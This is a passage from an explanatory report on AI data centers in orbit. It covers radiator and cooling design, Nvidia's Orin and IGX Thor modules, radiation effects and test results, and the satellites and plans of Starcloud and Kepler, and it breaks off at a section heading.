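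The size of that radiator is believable, because it has to shed 333 watts per square meter and a panel at 35°C, 45 degrees cooler than the electronics, gives off 460 watts per square meter from one face alone. The weight looks optimistic. At 5 kilograms for 6 square meters, it is about 0.8 kilograms per square meter, less than half the lightest figure in Turyshev's range of 2 to 10, which includes the supporting structure and puncture protection. Bargatin and colleagues call their thermal design preliminary, and their detailed simulations model how the chain swings when micrometeoroids hit it.

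Gaalema and colleagues go further by combining the solar panel, computer and radiator into one panel 1.7 meters square and less than 7 millimeters thick. Solar cells cover the front, and a thin gap keeps most of their heat away from the back. A water-filled vapor chamber sits behind the gap, and its aluminum rear wall is the radiator. A 7-by-20-centimeter computer module in the middle draws 1 kilowatt.

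The back of the panel has to shed about 460 watts of heat per square meter: 367 from the computer, 80 that leaks through from the solar cells and 12 from Earth. It can do this at 35°C, with the chips only about 6 degrees warmer. The panel weighs 3.1 kilograms per square meter, and three-quarters of that is the radiator, which also holds up the solar cells.

The cooling has no moving parts, and Sophia Space plans a similar approach for its satellites. But only one face can radiate, so the radiator has to be as large as the solar array. A separate radiator that radiates from both faces would need 27 to 41% of the array's area, depending on its temperature.

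The panel would supply too little power for a Rubin GPU. Even at 2 by 2 meters, the largest size the study considers, it would provide less than 1.5 kilowatts, so the design depends on custom chips that use less power. The full satellite would have about 16,000 panels in a sheet 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, weigh 150 tonnes and provide 16 megawatts for computing. Gaalema and colleagues have made only a rough thermal analysis and list a proper 3D simulation as future work. They name the sheet's stiffness as the most pressing structural risk.

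### A free heat sink, or impossible?

Space can absorb any amount of heat without warming up, and a radiator there needs no chillers or water supply. Supporters of orbital data centers sometimes call space a free heat sink, while critics say that cooling a data center there is impossible. The radiator is far from free because it has to be launched, and in Turyshev's base case it weighs 12.5 tonnes for each megawatt of computing.

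The claim that cooling is impossible is harder to defend. Turyshev's one-megawatt satellite needs 5,640 square meters of solar panels, more than twice the radiating surface it needs for cooling. At 16.9 tonnes, the panels are also heavier than the radiator. A company that can launch and unfold them can therefore deploy a structure larger than the radiator.

A radiator with liquid inside is more delicate than a solar panel, though, because a micrometeoroid can pierce a tube and drain the coolant. The expected number of punctures is proportional to the radiator's area and its time in orbit. If the expected number over a radiator's life is one, the chance of having no punctures is 37%. With four times the area, the chance falls to 2%. Large radiators therefore need separate sections with valves between them, so that a hole disables only one section. The valves and extra pipes add weight.

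Pumps also wear out. When an ammonia pump on the space station failed in 2010, astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. An orbital data center would have no astronauts on board, so it would have to carry spare pumps or use a design without pumps, such as the integrated panel. Nvidia's larger system, Kyber Galaxy, uses pumped liquid loops.

Heat already limits much smaller computers in orbit. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined measurements from BUPT-1, a satellite that carries ordinary commercial processors, and found that heat and available energy determined how much computing it could do. They also describe an AI model in orbit that had to stop when its hardware got too hot. Such a model loses its progress on a long task unless it has saved its work, so Li and colleagues want the software that assigns jobs to satellites to consider each satellite's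 temperature.

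## Jetson Orin and IGX Thor: the computers for satellites that are on sale

Jetson Orin and IGX Thor draw far less power than a Rubin GPU, which uses kilowatts, so they are much easier to cool. IGX Thor at its full 130 watts would need only about half a square meter of radiating surface, under the assumptions used above for a Rubin radiator at 45°C. Nvidia designed both computers for use on the ground, Orin mainly for robots and IGX Thor for factories and hospitals. Satellite builders adopted Orin anyway, and Nvidia's Chen Su told Network World that he would call it "the most popular GPU that people use for space".

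Orin is a family of modules, which are small boards that each hold a GPU, a CPU and memory and plug into a larger board. The table compares three Orin modules with the IGX Thor module, the T5000, using figures from Nvidia's Orin page and its February 2026 IGX Thor datasheet.

| | Orin NX 16GB | AGX Orin 64GB | AGX Orin Industrial | IGX Thor T5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU generation | Ampere | Ampere | Ampere | Blackwell |
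| Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | 157 | 275 | 248 | 2,070 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 64 GB | 64 GB, error-correcting | 128 GB, error-correcting |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 102 | 205 | 205 | 273 |
| Power (watts) | 10–40 | 15–60 | 15–75 | 40–130 |
| Size (mm) | 70 × 45 | 100 × 87 | 100 × 87 | 100 × 87 |

Nvidia also sells IGX Thor as a larger board, the T7000, with room for a second GPU that draws up to 300 watts. The T5000 is the more obvious choice for a small satellite.

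IGX Thor's main addition is a set of safety functions. The chip has a separate processor, the Functional Safety Island, which monitors the chip for faults and can run the most critical software. The chip can also test its own circuits and divide its GPU into isolated parts, so that a heavy job in one does not slow an urgent job in another. These functions follow ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. The safety processor is on the same chip as everything it monitors, which is a weakness in orbit because a fault that cuts power to the whole chip disables both.

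In most secure boot systems, permanent code in the chip checks the digital signature on the first piece of software, which then checks the next. Software without a valid signature does not start. This is useful on a satellite because its operator has to send updates by radio, but it does not protect against errors that occur after startup.

### Eight times the compute of what?

Network World reported that IGX Thor has eight times the compute of the "previous gold standard" for AI in space. Nvidia compares IGX Thor with IGX Orin, the previous industrial model, which uses the same generation of chip as Jetson Orin.

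As with the 25-fold claim for Space-1, the two ratings are for numbers of different lengths. Thor's 2,070 trillion operations per second are for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, while Nvidia's 2022 datasheet for AGX Orin specifies 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Dividing Thor's rating by the Industrial module's 248 gives 8.3, probably the source of the figure. In its Jetson Thor datasheet, Nvidia claims "over 7.5x" for the same Thor speed against AGX Orin, which matches 2,070 divided by AGX Orin's 275.

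With 8-bit numbers, Thor should run at half its 4-bit speed, or about four times as fast as Orin. It also draws more power, so at full power its speed per watt is about 1.7 times that of the AGX Orin 64GB and 2.4 times that of the Industrial version.

Thor has only a third more memory bandwidth than Orin. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token would take up about 56 GB in a 4-bit format. Reading that much from memory for each token limits Orin to about 3.7 tokens a second and Thor to about 4.9. Thor's larger memory may matter more than its extra bandwidth, because the model would nearly fill Orin's 64 GB.

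Nvidia's measurements of actual language models are consistent with this, although they are for the T7000 board with a second GPU. That setup was 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as the equivalent Orin system on six of the seven models and 4.9 times as fast on the other.

### Sending detections instead of pictures

Most satellites that carry these computers use them for onboard computing, and an example shows why. Suppose a satellite photographs a strip 20 km wide for one hour a day, with one pixel per square meter and four color bands of 12 bits each. It moves over the ground at about 7 km a second, so it covers roughly 500,000 square kilometers a day, about the area of Spain. Each square kilometer takes up 6 megabytes, which makes 3 terabytes a day. Lossless compression might reduce that to 1.5 terabytes.

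Li and colleagues report that their BUPT-2 satellite has four to six ten-minute contacts with the ground a day. With five contacts and a fast downlink of one gigabit per second, the imaging satellite could send down 375 gigabytes a day, which is a quarter of its pictures, and the rest would accumulate on board.

| What the satellite sends | Data per day | Time on the downlink |
|---|---|---|
| All images, compressed | 1.5 TB | 3 hours 20 minutes, or four days of contacts |
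| 10,000 ship detections with a small picture of each | 2 GB | 16 seconds |
| The same detections as text only | 1 MB | Less than a hundredth of a second |

The text version assumes 100 bytes per ship for its position, the time, the ship's type and the model's confidence. The small pictures are 256 by 256 pixels.

An Orin NX could do the analysis. If the detection model needs 200 billion operations per square kilometer, a day's images would need about 10¹⁷ operations. The Orin NX should perform about 78 trillion operations a second without sparsity. At a tenth of that speed, to allow for delays in moving data, the job would take about three and a half hours and use about 0.14 kilowatt-hours. The satellite could also send an urgent detection at its next contact with the ground, without waiting for the rest. Planet uses Nvidia hardware for this kind of work.

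The drawback of this saving is that a ship the model misses will not appear in the results. Li and colleagues warn that an operator may discard images that turn out to be important later. Sending small pictures with the detections lets people catch false alarms but not missed ships, so the satellite should also store some full images that people can request.

Improving the model after launch is slow too, because the uplink is much slower than the downlink. Li and colleagues calculate that a complete package of vision software would take 10.7 hours to upload at 200 kilobits per second, spread over about two weeks of contacts with the ground. Their update system sends only what has changed, which takes seconds if a tenth of the code is new. It would not help much with a large model whose parameters had all changed.

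### What ionizing radiation does to a chip

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes the ionizing radiation in low Earth orbit as mainly fast protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei). The radiation also includes a few heavier nuclei, which do more damage per particle.

Some of the damage builds up slowly as particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers. This charge changes the voltages at which the chip's transistors switch and makes them leak current, and eventually the chip stops working. Engineers measure the total absorbed dose of radiation in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram, and a krad is a thousand rads.

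A single particle can also cause an immediate error by flipping a bit, which is called a single-event upset. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a neural network stores the number 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits. A flipped bit in the control circuits can freeze the computer until it restarts, which engineers call a functional interrupt.

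Latch-up is more dangerous. Neighboring transistors form an unintended switch, and when a particle turns it on, current flows straight through the chip. *AstroPix* (2025), a study of a sensor for gamma-ray telescopes, describes the result as a runaway power draw. The current continues until something cuts the power, and it can burn out the chip before then.

### Defenses

Shielding reduces the total dose but adds weight. A box with 10-millimeter aluminum walls, just large enough for an AGX Orin or IGX Thor module, would weigh about a kilogram. The fastest particles still get through, and some produce secondary particles in the metal.

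Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data, usually enough to repair one flipped bit or detect two. The computer also reads through its memory regularly to repair single flips before a second can make the error irreparable, a process called scrubbing. Among the Orin modules, Nvidia lists error correction for main memory only on the Industrial version. IGX Thor has it as standard, and Nvidia says it reduces neither speed nor usable memory.

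Error correction does not catch mistakes in the calculation itself. Two processors can detect these by running the same calculation in lockstep, as SiliconANGLE suggested Space-1 might do. If their results differ, the computer has to repeat the calculation because it cannot determine which is right. With three processors, it can use the majority result. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) suggests adjusting the protection to the task, allowing more errors in background work than in decisions that affect safety.

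A watchdog is a timer that the software has to reset regularly. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer. A separate circuit can cut the power when the current jumps, which stops a latch-up if the circuit acts fast enough.

Operators can also carry spare computers or replace whole satellites every few years. The economics of computing in orbit therefore depend partly on the cost of chip failures over a satellite's lifetime.

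### Radiation tests of Orin and its relatives

The most useful public comparison of Orin and Xavier, the previous Jetson generation, is *Mixed Software/Hardware-based Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the European Space Agency (ESA). The project tested both with protons, heavy ions and a source of steady radiation.

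They express the risk of an interrupt as a cross-section, the number of interrupts divided by the number of particles per square centimeter. The last row of the table is an estimate for orbit, calculated from this cross-section and figures from Google's test of its own AI chip, described below. Those figures imply about 1.2 billion protons per square centimeter a year behind 10 millimeters of aluminum.

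| | Xavier | Orin |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit when switched on | 22–24 krad | 37–39 krad |
| Dose limit when switched off | 50 krad | 50 krad |
| No latch-up below (MeV·cm²/mg) | 15 | 30 |
| Interrupt cross-section, 200 MeV protons (cm²) | About 10⁻⁸ | About 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Estimated interrupts from protons in orbit | One a month | One every 12 years |

The estimate is rough because it treats all protons in orbit as equivalent to those in the beams and leaves out heavy ions, against which Orin's advantage over Xavier was only about fourfold. Thinner shielding would also let more particles through. Still, interrupts from protons look rare enough for a watchdog to handle. The 40 Orin modules Kepler has in orbit would have about three such interrupts a year in total.

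The latch-up row shows how densely a particle must deposit energy to cause latch-up. Particles that exceed 30 are rare but present in orbit. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*, report no latch-up at 37 and temperatures of up to 80°C, which is encouraging because heat makes latch-up more likely.

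The dose limits are less certain. In *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* (2023), Slater, Rutherford and colleagues found that an AGX Orin module worked only up to 19 krad, about half the limit found in Barcelona. They had expected the voltage regulators and memory around the main chip to be sensitive, which could explain the gap if the two groups tested modules with different parts. At the 150 rads a year that Google calculated, 19 krad would take more than a century to accumulate, or about 13 years at ten times that rate.

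*Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024), also from Barcelona, used the error reporting built into the module's Arm processor to trace where faults began inside the module. It was the first study to observe such errors in an embedded GPU. The Barcelona group later wrote a watchdog for the GPU that works with unmodified CUDA programs.

The same group and ESA tested Orin NX with heavy ions. It corrected about 80% of the recorded events itself, and a reboot cleared any latch-up. Futurum Group, an analyst firm that works for technology companies, cites these tests in *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*, but relies mainly on Orin's flights since 2024. It concludes that commercial GPUs are ready for long missions. That seems premature, since about a fifth of the events got past the built-in correction and the researchers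 who ran the tests say their testing is not exhaustive.

Older Jetsons have also been tested in proton beams. NASA's *NVidia Jetson TX2 SEE Test Report* covers a session in June 2018. *Testing the NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX Module for the SONATE-2 Nano Satellite* (2022) reports that researchers at the University of Würzburg exposed a Xavier NX to 10 krad of radiation without damaging it. Protons then caused one reboot and one error in its storage memory, so the researchers recommended keeping backup copies of its stored data.

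Google's results are more relevant to Space-1 because they come from the TPU, a data-center AI chip with stacked memory. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a test of the chip with 67 MeV protons. The chip gave a wrong result without warning (a silent error) once per 14 to 20 rads, had a memory error it could not correct once per 44 rads, and crashed once per 5,000 rads. At 150 rads a year, a chip would have 7 to 10 silent errors and three or four uncorrectable memory errors annually, and would crash once every 33 years.

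A chatbot could tolerate that many silent errors. A training run on 10,000 chips would have one every five to seven minutes, so its software would need to detect them.

Experience in orbit is encouraging but limited. According to Futurum, the first Orin NX adapted for space flew in August 2024, in a small satellite built by the American company Aethero. Li and colleagues flew two Raspberry Pi computers and two AI accelerators on the satellite BUPT-1, none of them made by Nvidia or hardened against radiation. The team saw no radiation errors over several months, though some may have gone undetected.

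### What "radiation approved" can mean

Thor itself does not seem to have a published radiation test. Nvidia's datasheet gives no dose limit, error rate or latch-up threshold, and does not mention space. The only public indication of its radiation tolerance seems to be Huang's keynote remark that "Thor is radiation approved".

No space agency or standards body grants a general approval by that name. Huang may have meant that Nvidia or a customer had tested Thor in a beam and found the results good enough, or that a satellite builder had accepted it for a particular mission. Even then, a chip that suits a three-year mission in low orbit may not suit a ten-year mission in a harsher orbit. His phrase also leaves unclear whether he meant the chip alone or a complete module, and Slater and colleagues argue that engineers need to test the module.

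Thor's safety standards do not ensure thorough radiation testing. Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues say that chips built to ISO 26262 receive minimal radiation testing, and that some are not tested for latch-up.

*EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2025), which documents a NASA test of another AI chip, is more specific and gives the date and type of beam. Even a good report applies only to the version tested because, according to *AstroPix*, small changes in a chip's design or manufacture can alter how it responds. Traditional qualification for space therefore includes testing samples from each production batch. Nvidia could settle much of the question by publishing its results for Thor.

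### Commercial or radiation-hardened

Radiation-hardened processors use special circuits, materials and manufacturing to resist these effects, but they are much slower. The RAD750, which runs NASA's Perseverance rover, has a single core at up to 200 megahertz, while AGX Orin has 12 cores at 2.2 gigahertz and a GPU. Hardened boards can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with a few thousand at most for an Orin module.

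*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules out hardened chips for affordable AI in orbit because they cost more, perform worse and are several manufacturing generations behind. But the paper also notes that Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, uses a hardened version of AMD's Versal chip, whose manufacturing process is about as modern as Orin's.

The case for hardening is strongest where a failure could end the mission. *Trikarenos* (2024) describes a small research processor with three cores that vote on every step and memory that corrects its own errors. In a 55-minute test, the processor received about as many protons as it would in 2,500 years behind Google's assumed shielding. It corrected all 8,249 memory errors and crashed once. Its cross-section for crashes was about 1/37 of Orin's cross-section for interrupts, but it is a microcontroller and could not run a large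 AI model.

Some products fall in between, such as Teledyne e2v's space version of a commercial 16-core Arm processor. The company has published its tests of the chip for total radiation dose, latch-up and upsets. Buyers get a fairly fast CPU with documented reliability, but not the GPU or CUDA software that make Orin attractive for AI.

Many satellites can carry both a radiation-hardened computer and an Orin. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* describes hardened processors as adequate for routine control and for pointing the satellite, but too slow for AI. A small hardened computer can therefore keep the satellite running and switch Orin off and on again when it freezes. If Orin fails permanently, the satellite can no longer analyze images on board, but its operator can still control it and download the images for analysis on the ground, which is slower.

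## Starcloud: data-center GPUs in orbit

Starcloud, a startup based in Redmond, Washington, put a full data-center GPU in orbit instead of a small computer like Orin. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, launched on a SpaceX rocket on November 2, 2025, carrying a single Nvidia H100. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* compares the satellite to a dorm-room refrigerator in size and weight, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives its mass as about 60 kilograms.

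The H100 ran Gemma, one of Google's small open-weight models, and sent replies to the ground. (Starcloud says it ran "Google's Gemini", but almost certainly means Gemma, which Google built with the same technology.) In December 2025, the company also trained a model on the satellite using NanoGPT. NanoGPT is a short open-source program for training small language models, though GeekWire calls it a large language model. Its introductory exercise produces a model with about 10 million parameters in three minutes on a single A100, the H100's predecessor. If Starcloud trained a model of that size, the run needed about half as much energy as a laptop battery holds.

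Starcloud says the satellite offered about 100 times the GPU computing previously available in orbit, but the multiple depends on the measure. An Orin NX had been in orbit since August 2024, and the H100's rating for 8-bit numbers is only about 25 times the Orin NX's.

### One H100 on a small satellite's power

Starcloud-1's power supply seems far too small to run an H100 continuously. Starcloud said in March 2026 that its next satellite would have about 100 times the power of the first, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation for Orbital Data Centers*. The company now plans 8 kilowatts for that satellite, which implies roughly 80 watts for Starcloud-1. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 80 watts could run it at full power for less than three hours a day, even if the rest of the satellite used nothing.

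Tracking data on Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1* page show the satellite orbiting about 500 km up, at a 45-degree tilt to the equator. It can therefore spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in Earth's shadow, so the GPU probably runs in bursts from a battery.

Short bursts also make cooling much easier. Radiating an average of 80 watts takes only about 0.15 square meters of surface at 45°C, before allowing for absorbed heat. During a burst at 700 watts, the satellite's metal can absorb the excess heat. If the 60-kilogram satellite were mostly aluminum and the heat spread evenly, it would warm by less than 1°C a minute. Starcloud-1 could therefore have completed all its published demonstrations without solving the cooling problem that a continuously running data center would face.

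Starcloud has released little evidence of how the chip performed in orbit. Its August 2026 announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), lists the satellite's firsts but gives no temperatures, fault counts or running hours, and does not describe the cooling system. Nvidia has probably seen more evidence. According to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, said that Nvidia invested because of the flight data and checked the technology more thoroughly than any venture capital firm had.

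It is also unclear how long the H100 worked. According to Sonik, ground stations were still receiving data from the satellite on November 7, 2026, a year after launch. This shows that its radio and power system had survived, but not that the GPU had.

Even a year without a visible fault would be weak evidence of reliability. Google's proton tests suggest that a data-center AI chip running continuously in low orbit would make seven to ten silent errors a year. An H100 that ran a tenth of the time might make only one, and nobody would notice it without checking the results.

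Starcloud-1 showed that an H100 can survive a launch and run and train models in orbit, but only on a small scale. At 80 watts, it would use about 700 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $30 at the wholesale US electricity price Starcloud uses in its comparisons. An H100 on the ground could use nearly nine times as much. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) seems to have licensed the satellite as an experiment, judging by the file number in Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*. Sacra reported that the company had disclosed no revenue as of May 2026.

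### The next satellites

Starcloud-2, meant to be Starcloud's first commercial satellite, is late. In July 2025, the company promised on its website that the satellite, with a GPU cluster and permanent storage, would be fully operational by 2026. In March 2026, it was planning to launch that October. By August, it had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on shared rocket flights in 2027, so Starcloud-1 remains its only satellite in orbit as of December 2026.

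The March plan for Starcloud-2 called for several Nvidia GPUs, including a Blackwell B200, and a server from Amazon's cloud business. The American Bazaar also mentions a bitcoin-mining computer. The planned first customers include US government agencies and Crusoe, an American company that rents out AI computing.

| | Starcloud-1 | Starcloud-2 | Starcloud-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In orbit | Two booked for 2027 | In development |
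| Nvidia hardware | One H100 | Several GPUs, including a B200 | Possibly Space-1 |
| Power | About 80 watts (estimate) | 8 kilowatts | 200 kilowatts |
| Mass | 60 kg | – | About 3,000 kg |
| Mass per kilowatt | About 750 kg | – | 15 kg |

The two Starcloud-2 satellites together could power roughly one of Nvidia's standard servers with eight B200s, which draws up to about 14 kilowatts. This would be a real service, though a very small one, if customers pay for it and it runs around the clock.

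Starcloud-3 is much larger. Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation* describes it as a 200-kilowatt, three-ton spacecraft designed for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. It would have slightly less power than a single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws on the ground.

The mass looks very optimistic. In Turyshev's model, the solar panels and radiators alone weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, which would be almost six tonnes for a satellite of this power. Starcloud would have to halve that and then allow for the mass of the computers, structure and propulsion.

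Starcloud is also helping Nvidia develop Space-1 and hopes to fly the module in late 2028, a year after Nvidia's Chen Su said it would be available. Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension* reports that the engineers still have to decide where to put the shielding against ionizing radiation, how to make the hardware survive a launch, and how hot to run the chip. The Rubin GPU already exists and only the module is missing, although Payload says that the chip "still has to be built". Starcloud's plan may change now that Nvidia's space page lists Kyber Galaxy instead of Space-1.

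Starcloud has raised a lot of money for a company with 25 employees. It raised $170 million in March 2026 at a $1.1 billion valuation to pay for satellites and factory space, according to its law firm, Goodwin (2026). In August it raised another $250 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, with Nvidia and Cisco among the new investors. Nvidia invested $25 million, according to one unnamed source. Starcloud is using some of the money to set up production lines for Starcloud-3 in Woodinville, Washington.

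Launching the satellites may be harder than building them. SpaceX plans to retire its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 and has paused new bookings for shared flights. Starship did not reach orbit until September 28, 2026, and SpaceX cut that mission short after an engine problem (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). Johnston has said it would be "challenging" for Starcloud if it could not book any SpaceX launches in 2029.

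### The application for 88,000 satellites

Starcloud applied to the FCC on February 4, 2026, for permission to operate up to 88,000 satellites (Starcloud, 2026). They would fly 600 to 850 km up, above the line between day and night, where sunlight is nearly continuous. Customers would reach them through laser links to other companies' networks, such as Starlink or Kepler. In May, Starcloud ordered more than 50 Starlink laser terminals for at least 25 spacecraft. The FCC had not approved the constellation by August.

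According to the debris report filed with the application, several pumps circulate a liquid to cool the computers. The solar panels power the computers directly through voltage regulators, and small batteries keep only the satellite's basic systems running. This saves weight, but the computers have to stop whenever the satellite enters Earth's shadow. At 600 km, these eclipses would occur on every orbit for about three months a year and last up to 20 minutes, although Starcloud calls them rare.

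Starcloud is aiming for 20 gigawatts across 88,000 satellites, or 227 kilowatts each, so the application is presumably for something like Starcloud-3. At three tonnes per satellite, launching them would take about 2,600 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. The company expects each satellite to last five years, according to its *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* form, so replacements would take another 530 flights a year. Johnston's production target of 100 satellites a week would sustain a fleet of only about 26,000.

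The replacement rate also worries astronomers. The American Astronomical Society (2026) told the FCC that about 17,600 satellites would burn up in the atmosphere every year, leaving metal particles that could affect the climate and telescope observations. It objected that Starcloud had not submitted an environmental assessment.

Some satellites will fail before their operators can bring them down. Starcloud calculates that a dead satellite at 850 km would take 16.2 years to fall. The company promises that at least 99% of disposals will succeed and is aiming for 99.9%. At those rates, 88 to 880 satellites from each full set of 88,000 would be left dead in orbit, although those in lower orbits would come down sooner.

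### A five-gigawatt station

The constellation grew out of the founders' interest in an older and more ambitious idea, solar power stations in space. These stations lose most of their energy on the way to the ground, as Johnston explained in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*. Since much of that power would end up in data centers anyway, the founders decided to put the data centers in space, where the power is generated.

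*Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024) proposed a single station with 5 gigawatts of computing. Rockets would deliver containers of about 300 racks each, which would dock to a central spine with shared power, cooling and data connections. The containers would sit within a few hundred meters of each other because training a large model requires fast links between all its GPUs. Failed or outdated containers could be replaced. Starcloud still plans a station like this, called Starcloud-4, but its FCC application covers only separate satellites that never dock.

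The station's solar array would measure about 4 km by 4 km. Feilden and colleagues assume ordinary silicon cells that convert 22% of sunlight and cover 90% of the array. An array of 16 square kilometers would then produce 4.3 gigawatts, so it would have to be slightly larger to power the station.

For the radiators, they assume an average temperature of 20°C and a white coating that absorbs only 9% of sunlight. Each square meter of panel gives off heat from both faces:

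770 watts emitted − 123 absorbed from the Sun − 14 absorbed from Earth = 633 watts

At that rate, 5 gigawatts would need 7.9 square kilometers of radiator, about half the area of the solar array.

The 14 watts is too low because the calculation assumes the coating reflects Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. With that corrected and Earth in view of both faces, the radiators shed about 530 watts per square meter and need a fifth more area. But the paper's 20°C radiator temperature is much lower than newer chips need. Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, and a radiator at that temperature would shed about 820 watts per square meter, so the paper's radiator area is plausible.

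The launch assumptions are much weaker. The paper's estimate is based on a future rocket that would carry 100 tonnes for $5 million. The paper gives this as $30 per kilogram, but the correct figure is $50. It then compares the ten-year cost of a 40-megawatt data center on the ground and in orbit, leaving out the computers because they would cost about the same in both places. The total is $167 million on the ground, mostly for electricity, and $8.2 million in orbit.

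That comparison puts the computers, solar panels and radiators for 40 megawatts on one rocket, which allows only 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt. By the paper's figures, the solar cells could weigh up to 40 tonnes and the shielding another 40. That would leave 20 tonnes for the radiators, the structure and 300 racks, which weigh about 400 tonnes on the ground. According to another part of the paper, the solar panels and radiators need about as many launches as the computers, so the cost table omits at least half of the launches.

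Starcloud's newer design, Starcloud-3, is heavier. At 15 kilograms per kilowatt, 40 megawatts would weigh 600 tonnes and need six launches, which would cost $30 million at the paper's price. Orbit would still be much cheaper than the ground. But the company now says that Starcloud-3 can compete with data centers on the ground at a launch price of about $500 per kilogram. At that price, launching 600 tonnes would cost $300 million, almost twice the paper's $167 million total for the ground. The paper's conclusion depends on launch prices falling to about a tenth of the company's current target.

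### Are the radiators light enough?

The main technical objection is that radiators able to cool such a station would be too heavy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that radiators from the space station era shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiator for a single Starcloud-3 would weigh 15 tonnes, five times the planned weight of the whole satellite.

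Starcloud responds that it is developing a much lighter radiator that unfolds in orbit, and that the station's radiators would still be smaller than its solar array. Forethought is also fairly optimistic, estimating that carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. A Starcloud-3 radiator would then weigh between 0.6 and 1.2 tonnes, and the spacecraft could fit within three tonnes if its solar panels are very light too. But even at 360 watts per kilogram, the radiators for the original 40-megawatt station would weigh 111 tonnes, more than the single rocket in the cost comparison could carry.

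Nobody has flown a radiator this light at close to the necessary size. Starcloud-2 is supposed to carry a large unfolding radiator, so its flights in 2027 should be the first real test of the company's approach to cooling. Starcloud-1 could run its computers in short bursts and let its metal absorb the heat, but Starcloud-2 could not, because its 8 kilowatts of computers would run continuously.

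## Kepler Communications and Axiom Space: computing on a relay network

Kepler Communications, a satellite operator in Toronto, has spread many small computers across a network, whereas Starcloud put one large GPU on a single satellite. On March 16, 2026, the day of Nvidia's announcement, Kepler (2026) said it was bringing 40 Jetson Orin modules into service on ten satellites, presumably four on each. The satellites mainly relay other satellites' data by laser, and the modules can analyze that data on the way.

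A Falcon 9 rocket launched the ten satellites from California on January 11, 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Kepler Begins Deployment of Space-Based Optical Data Relay Network* (2026). Each weighs about 300 kilograms. SatNews' *Kepler Communications' next-generation optical data relay constellation launched* (2026) describes their orbit as sun-synchronous, meaning they pass over any given place at about the same local time each day. Kepler's own figure is ten satellites, but Deutscher (2026), in *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding*, counts 12 relay satellites, perhaps by including test satellites from 2023.

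Each satellite has at least four laser terminals, according to BetaKit's *Kepler Communications' space-based data centres come online* (2026). The links carry up to 2.5 gigabits per second in each direction. Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, compares aiming the lasers to holding one on a baseball 6,500 km away while moving at 7.5 km per second. This slightly overstates the difficulty. The receiving lens is about as wide as a baseball, but a beam from a lens that size spreads to more than 100 meters over that distance, so the aim can be off by tens of meters.

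### From a customer's satellite to the ground

A customer's satellite first needs a laser terminal that follows the standard of the Space Development Agency, a US military agency that builds satellite networks. The *Kepler Connect Brochure* (Kepler, 2026) lists a 15-kilogram terminal that draws 70 watts and a 3-kilogram terminal that draws 40 watts. The satellite points its terminal at a Kepler satellite within range and sends its data.

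The Kepler satellite can run the job on its own Orin modules, pass it to another satellite or share it among several. The network uses the internet protocol, so customers' software can address the satellites much like servers on the ground. If one satellite becomes unavailable, its work can move to the others. The result travels from satellite to satellite until it reaches one within range of a ground station.

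Sharing a job between satellites works well when it divides into independent parts, such as a thousand separate pictures, but badly when it is a single large AI model. An Orin module reads its own memory at 102 to 205 gigabytes per second, while a 2.5-gigabit link carries only about 0.3 gigabytes per second. Light also takes 22 milliseconds to travel 6,500 km, and a language model split between satellites would have a similar delay for every token.

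Customers cannot always reach the network either. Kepler's brochure gives 95% availability anywhere in low Earth orbit above 400 km, but the brochure describes a network with two rings of satellites, nearly at right angles to each other. The ten satellites now in orbit seem to form only one ring. Deutscher reports that coverage will reach 95% with the satellites Kepler plans to launch in 2028.

### Why not carry your own computer?

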